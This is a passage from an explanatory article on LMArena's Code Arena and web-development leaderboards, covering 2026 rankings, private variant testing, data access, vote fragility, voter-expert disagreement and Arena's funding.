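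A model that named a nonexistent package in WebDev Arena would usually lose the battle or tie with another broken app. In Code Arena, the same model may find and fix the error, so the votes also reflect how well it checks and repairs its own work. The launch post gives no failure rate to compare with the 18% of WebDev Arena votes that were "both bad", so it's unclear how much the new tools helped.

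LMArena lists three criteria for voters: whether the app does its job, is easy to use and matches the request. The main leaderboard, however, gives each model only one score. A model that builds attractive apps with small bugs could therefore score the same as one that builds plain apps that work perfectly.

LMArena rightly started the new leaderboard from zero and left out the old votes, on the grounds that they came from a different environment with different rules. Scores on the two leaderboards can't be compared directly, because they come from separate regressions, each with its own arbitrary zero point. On 16 December 2025, LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2025) ranked an Anthropic model first with 1518, based on 66,698 votes on 31 models. That is 155 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's old score of 1363, but the gap doesn't imply the 71% win rate that it would on a single scale. Even a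 model that took part in both arenas couldn't reliably connect the two scales, because it would have been doing different work in each.

The new setup didn't remove the problem the JSON experiment exposed. A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. In March 2026, Arena added versions of GPT-5.4 that ran in the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and labelled them "codex-harness". Other entries have labels such as "High" and "Max" for how much reasoning the model does before answering. These labels show more clearly which setup was scored, but someone who uses the same model in another harness or at a lower setting may still get different results.

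### Seven kinds of web app

Code Arena's tasks also became more varied, and in February 2026 Arena split the leaderboard into one for single HTML documents and one for React apps with several files. It added a leaderboard for apps based on an image in April and one for "full-stack" development in July.

Arena then analysed more than 250,000 requests from five months and defined seven overlapping categories:

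- designs based on an existing product or site
- marketing and information sites
- dashboards and other data tools
- consumer apps, such as shops and chat services
- games
- simulations
- tools for making or editing content

Designs based on something familiar were the most common, at about 29% of requests, and simulations made up 15.3%. Over time, the share of marketing sites, data tools and consumer apps grew, while the share of games and simulations shrank. The overall score therefore came to depend more on ordinary business software.

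Chess still appeared among the requests, but one user now specified legal-move highlighting, checkmate detection, a move history and an optional computer opponent. These details give voters specific features to check, which "build a game of chess" did not.

Each category leaderboard applies the main leaderboard's method to only the votes in that category. When Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were current, Claude ranked high in every category, and GPT-5.5 was especially strong in games and simulations. Meta's Muse Spark did best on marketing sites, consumer apps and designs based on existing products, so someone building an online shop had good reason to consider it even if it ranked lower overall.

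### The rankings in 2026

First place in web development changed hands quickly:

| Date | First in web development | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking | 1,567 |
| 19 June | Claude Fable 5 | 1,654 |
| Mid-July | Kimi K3 | 1,679 |
| Early August | Claude Opus 5 (Max) | 1,705 |
| Early September | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1,765 |

The June figures are the highest scores on Arena's charts of score against price from 5 June (Arena, 2026) and 19 June (Arena, 2026). By 19 June the leaderboard had 391,241 votes on 90 models, nearly six times as many votes as in December. In July, Arena discarded all of Fable 5's Code Arena votes from before 1 July, including those behind the score of 1,654, and gave no reason in its changelog.

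Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place in the week of 13 to 19 July, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena's rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home). Two weeks later, the report listed Kimi K3 second in web development with 1,676 points, 29 behind Claude Opus 5 (Max), but 13th in text chat. Claude Opus 5 was not in the top five for text.

The text and web development rankings for early September differed in much the same way. IT之家 reported Claude Fable 5 first in text with 1,507 points. The top ten were within about 15 points of each other, so the first-placed model would beat the tenth in only about 52% of battles. In web development, Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) reportedly led by 77 points, enough to win about 61% of battles against the second-placed model. Fable 5 (Max), from the family that led in text, was reportedly only eighth.

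Someone choosing a model for web development from the text ranking would have picked the wrong one in both months. The text ranking also understated how much the choice mattered. Most chat answers from the strongest models are probably good enough that people vote by taste. Their web apps still differ visibly, such as when a button does nothing or a layout breaks on a small screen.

Even general skill at coding questions doesn't fully predict the web-development ranking. On the separate coding leaderboard in IT之家's September report, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 tied for first with 1,552 points, and Fable 5 was one point behind.

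The September order is out of date, as Arena has since added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, Kimi K3.1 Pro and other models to the web-development leaderboard. Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) ranked eighth on Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November 2026. Its score of 1,502 was 25 points below Gemini 4 Carbon's.

Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), from the same day, ranked Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) first with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (Max). Gemini 4 Carbon was seventh. Arena calculates this index separately from the web-development ranking, using about a million sessions in which people gave agents real work. It draws on signals such as whether the agent completed the task, whether the user praised it or complained, and how reliably it used the command line. Because the index doesn't come from people choosing between two apps, the 107-point lead can't be converted into a win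 rate the way a Code Arena lead can.

The index also depends on how Arena defines its signals. Until October, the command-line signal measured how quickly a model recovered from an error, so models got no credit for avoiding errors. Many models' scores shifted when Arena corrected this. On task completion alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) was slightly ahead of Fable 5.2, 1,346 to 1,338, so Fable's large overall lead must come mostly from the other signals. Fable's median task cost $33.11 and took an hour, compared with $2.17 and 17 minutes for Gemini 4 Carbon.

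## How far can an arena ranking be trusted as a measure of capability?

An arena ranking can mislead even if every voter is careful and honest, because developers can enter many versions of a model under code names and publish only the one that does best. To find out how common this was, Singh and colleagues (2025) sampled battles from the live site between January and March 2025 for *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They traced 27 unreleased variants in the text arena and another 16 on the vision leaderboard to Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4. They also traced 10 in the text arena to Google. They did not count variants in the coding arenas. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models LMArena also ranked.

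The one model Meta published entered the text leaderboard in second place, but it wasn't the version of Llama 4 that people could download. In a statement reprinted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the downloadable version as a separate entry.

### The best of 27 tries

Suppose a developer enters 27 copies of the same model. Their scores will differ slightly by chance, and the highest will probably be too high. If each score has a standard error (the typical size of its error) of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average. This overestimate grows slowly as copies are added and shrinks with more votes, since four times as many votes halve the standard error.

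| Identical copies entered | Best score too high by (standard error 10) | Best score too high by (standard error 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 11 points |

Singh and colleagues entered the same version of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, twice on the live site without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

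LMArena correctly replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a developer who publishes the 1,069 score and drops the 1,052 still benefits from that noise. The 38-point gap between the 32B variants slightly exceeds its margin of error of about 34 points, so voters probably did prefer one variant.

Using a simulation based on real arena data, LMArena estimated the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fits the table if 3,000 votes give a standard error of about 5 points. The preprint of *The Leaderboard Illusion* had suggested much larger gains of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and, inconsistently, about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Those gains would require scores with standard deviations of roughly 65 and 27 points. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread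 arbitrarily, and its estimate of the effect of luck is more believable.

LMArena added that the bias disappears as new votes come in, but this happens gradually. If the 3,000 pre-release votes stay in the calculation, another 2,000 votes reduce an 11-point bias only to about 7 points.

Fresh votes also can't remove the rest of the advantage, because variants really do differ and a developer who tests 27 of them can find the one voters like best. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and each measured score has a standard error of 5, the winner will score about 22 points above the average variant. About 4 of those points are luck and will fade as new votes come in, leaving a real advantage of about 18 points.

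In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena argued that part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers select their best model. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes LMArena as saying it is "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. This is a fair defence of a popularity ranking but a weaker defence of a capability ranking, because the 18 points may come from a friendlier tone or longer answers, and a rival that tested only one version had no chance to gain them.

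Singh and colleagues call the private testing undisclosed, which is partly right. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, had published rules for anonymous pre-release testing in March 2024, but it was only after the criticism that LMArena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants. Some small labs may not have known they could, since the researchers found no private models from academic labs.

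### Who gets the data

Private variants also give developers data, because a developer that runs its own model can collect the requests users send it in battles. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Chatbot Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. A single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for the startup Reka.

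To test how useful arena data is for training, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training data that came from arena battles. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the arena, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

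| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on arena data more than doubled the win rate on ArenaHard but did not improve general knowledge. LMArena correctly objected that ArenaHard is an automatic test with no human votes, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much in Chatbot Arena. The final paper's abstract limits the claim to ArenaHard. Still, ArenaHard's rankings closely match the arena's, and it would be surprising if none of the gain carried over. VisionArena reports much the same pattern for a model trained on arena chats about images, though it also relied on an automatic judge for preference.

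Knowing past requests helps predict later ones because people repeat them. Of the requests Singh and colleagues saw in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. WebDev Arena's requests must have been even easier to predict, since so many users clicked the same few sample requests.

LMArena said it sampled models unevenly because showing the best models more often gives users a better experience, and big labs have more of the best models. Under Arena's testing policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated on 30 April 2026, new and leading models can still get extra battles. Arena says reweighting keeps this from biasing the scores, but reweighting doesn't change who receives the requests.

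### How few votes can change first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes that could be deleted to change which model ranks first. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes, and refitted the Bradley-Terry model to check that the order had actually changed.

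| Data | Results deleted | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench, with expert voters | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In Chatbot Arena, one version of GPT-4 lost two votes to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes moved it above another version of GPT-4.

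This test mostly shows that the top two models were close. The Vision Arena data cover 17 models, so the average model was in about 3,500 battles, and luck alone would typically change its number of wins by about 30, which is close to the effect of deleting 28 votes. Basketball results were even more fragile than the votes in Vision Arena or WebDev Arena, and people still treat basketball scores as meaningful. The top two models' confidence intervals should also show that they were close, but intervals aren't a complete safeguard. Huang and colleagues found cases where a model was the sole leader according to its interval and lost that status after they removed a few votes.

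MT-bench, a set of 80 fixed questions, was much more robust. Huang and colleagues think its expert voters and carefully designed questions may explain this. But it also ranks only six models, and first place is harder to overturn when the models' scores are further apart. They didn't test Copilot Arena, but six models shared first place there at the end.

Deliberate manipulation is a bigger worry, because an attacker can choose which votes to add. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few hundred planted votes, out of 1.7 million, could change the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking. Careless voting can also distort rankings. In another experiment, replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Researchers have proposed logins, limits on voting and software that detects suspicious votes. Vision Arena and Code Arena have far fewer votes than the text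 arena, so the same number of planted votes would probably affect their rankings more.

### What voters can't see

Experts often disagree with the people who voted in WebDev Arena. For *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had two experts rejudge 100 pairs of apps from the arena's published votes, with both apps running. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with each other 91.3% of the time, but with the original voters only 77.4% of the time. The gap was much smaller in a similar check on Vision Arena, where voters agreed with the experts almost as often as the experts agreed with one another.

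The sample was small, and Li and colleagues had already removed apps that failed to run, which are the easiest to judge, so agreement over all battles was probably higher. Random voting mistakes push the models' scores closer together without changing their order, but the order does change if voters regularly choose the prettier app over the one that works better. The study doesn't show which kind of mistake voters made.

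Some of the disagreement came from people using different standards. When the experts were given a checklist for each request, covering its purpose and the app's appearance and behaviour, their agreement with each other rose from 65% to 92%, counting ties.

Automatic judges could not replace human judges in 2025. On 654 pairs that experts had labelled with the help of checklists, the best model, GPT-4.1, matched the experts' choice 70.3% of the time, compared with 84.6% for human judges. An AI agent that clicked through the apps matched it 60.6% of the time. In a separate test of individual features, the agent often marked a working feature as broken because it had failed to operate it, while models that only read the code accepted features that didn't work. Much stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what an automatic judge can do now.

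Some qualities of an app barely show on the screen. *WebCoderBench* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,572 real requests from a company's AI service and used 24 measures to score the apps that 14 AI systems built in response. GPT-5-Codex came second for visual quality but last for maintainability, meaning how easily programmers can change the code later. GPT-5 came first overall but last for accessibility, which covers how well apps work for disabled users, on phones and in different browsers. Someone trying an app on a laptop for a minute would be unlikely to notice either weakness.

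WebCoderBench also misses some aspects of code quality. It measures maintainability only by the amount of repeated code and the share of comments, so a model that writes clear code with few comments scores badly. None of its 24 measures is a dedicated security test. An app that stores passwords in plain text could win its battle in Code Arena and also score well on WebCoderBench.

The overall score also depends on whose priorities count. Liu and colleagues set the weights with a survey of 141 people at one company. Programmers gave visual quality 8.6% of the weight and designers gave it 20.8%, though only two designers took part. An arena's ranking also weights such qualities, but the weights are unstated and depend on who happens to vote.

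The problem also affects the other two arenas. In Vision Arena, a user who asks for help with homework may not be able to tell which answer is right. Copilot Arena's voters were programmers who could read the code, but they usually decided within seconds and without running it.

### A score has no fixed meaning

Even if an arena had none of these problems and measured preferences perfectly, its scores wouldn't be amounts of capability. Huang and colleagues explain that Chatbot Arena fixed its arbitrary zero point by giving one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, a score of 1,114.

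The same score gap can also reflect very different gaps in ability. If voters always chose a right answer over a wrong one and otherwise picked at random, a model that is right 60% of the time would beat one that is right 50% of the time in 55% of battles, a lead of about 35 Arena points. A model that is right 99% of the time would have the same lead over one that is right 89% of the time, even though it makes one-eleventh as many mistakes.

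The rating gap between two models also depends on the requests. Two models that both answer every easy question correctly will look equal until somebody asks a hard one. A widening gap between old and new models could therefore come from better models, harder requests or a change in voters' taste. The forum post *What is LMArena actually measuring* points out that people could use the scores for medium-term projections of AI capabilities, but that it's unclear what the scores mean in the real world. A forecaster could use the trend as a clue, but would need some outside measure, such as which tasks the models can complete, to work out what a gain in points means for a model's abilities.

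Retiring models makes comparisons over time even harder. Singh and colleagues simulated an arena with four models in which users gradually moved from one kind of task to another. When one model left halfway through, the final ranking differed from the one produced when all four stayed, because the missing model's record came almost entirely from the old tasks. On the actual leaderboard, they counted 205 models that had almost stopped receiving battles, while LMArena listed only 47 as retired. Arena now publishes a list of retired models, so readers can identify them, but the list doesn't update their scores.

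### Who pays for the ranking

Arena earns its money from the companies it ranks. In September 2025, it began selling evaluations based on its users' feedback to AI developers and other businesses. By June 2026, its annualized revenue had reached $100 million, more than three times the December level, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026). This income depends on how much customers use the service, so it isn't guaranteed from year to year.

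Arena has a financial reason to keep its largest customers happy, and many of its decisions affect them. It chooses which models get extra battles, when to retire a model and how many private variants it has room for. It also sells developers information about what its users like, which can help them build models that do well in its arenas. This doesn't mean that a developer can buy a higher rank, and votes still determine the scores.

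The April 2026 policy limits some of this freedom. Once Arena starts testing a publicly available model, it can't stop the test, and it releases the score at the end. Developers may still enter several variants of an unreleased model, see the results privately and decide which one to release. If they release one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes".

In 2025, LMArena promised a threshold of 2,000 new votes, but only for models whose developers had tested more than ten at once. The current rule covers every model tested this way, but doesn't specify a number. The policy also has no rules on conflicts of interest. Outsiders can use Arena's open-source ranking code to check its calculations, but only on the fraction of votes that Arena chooses to release.
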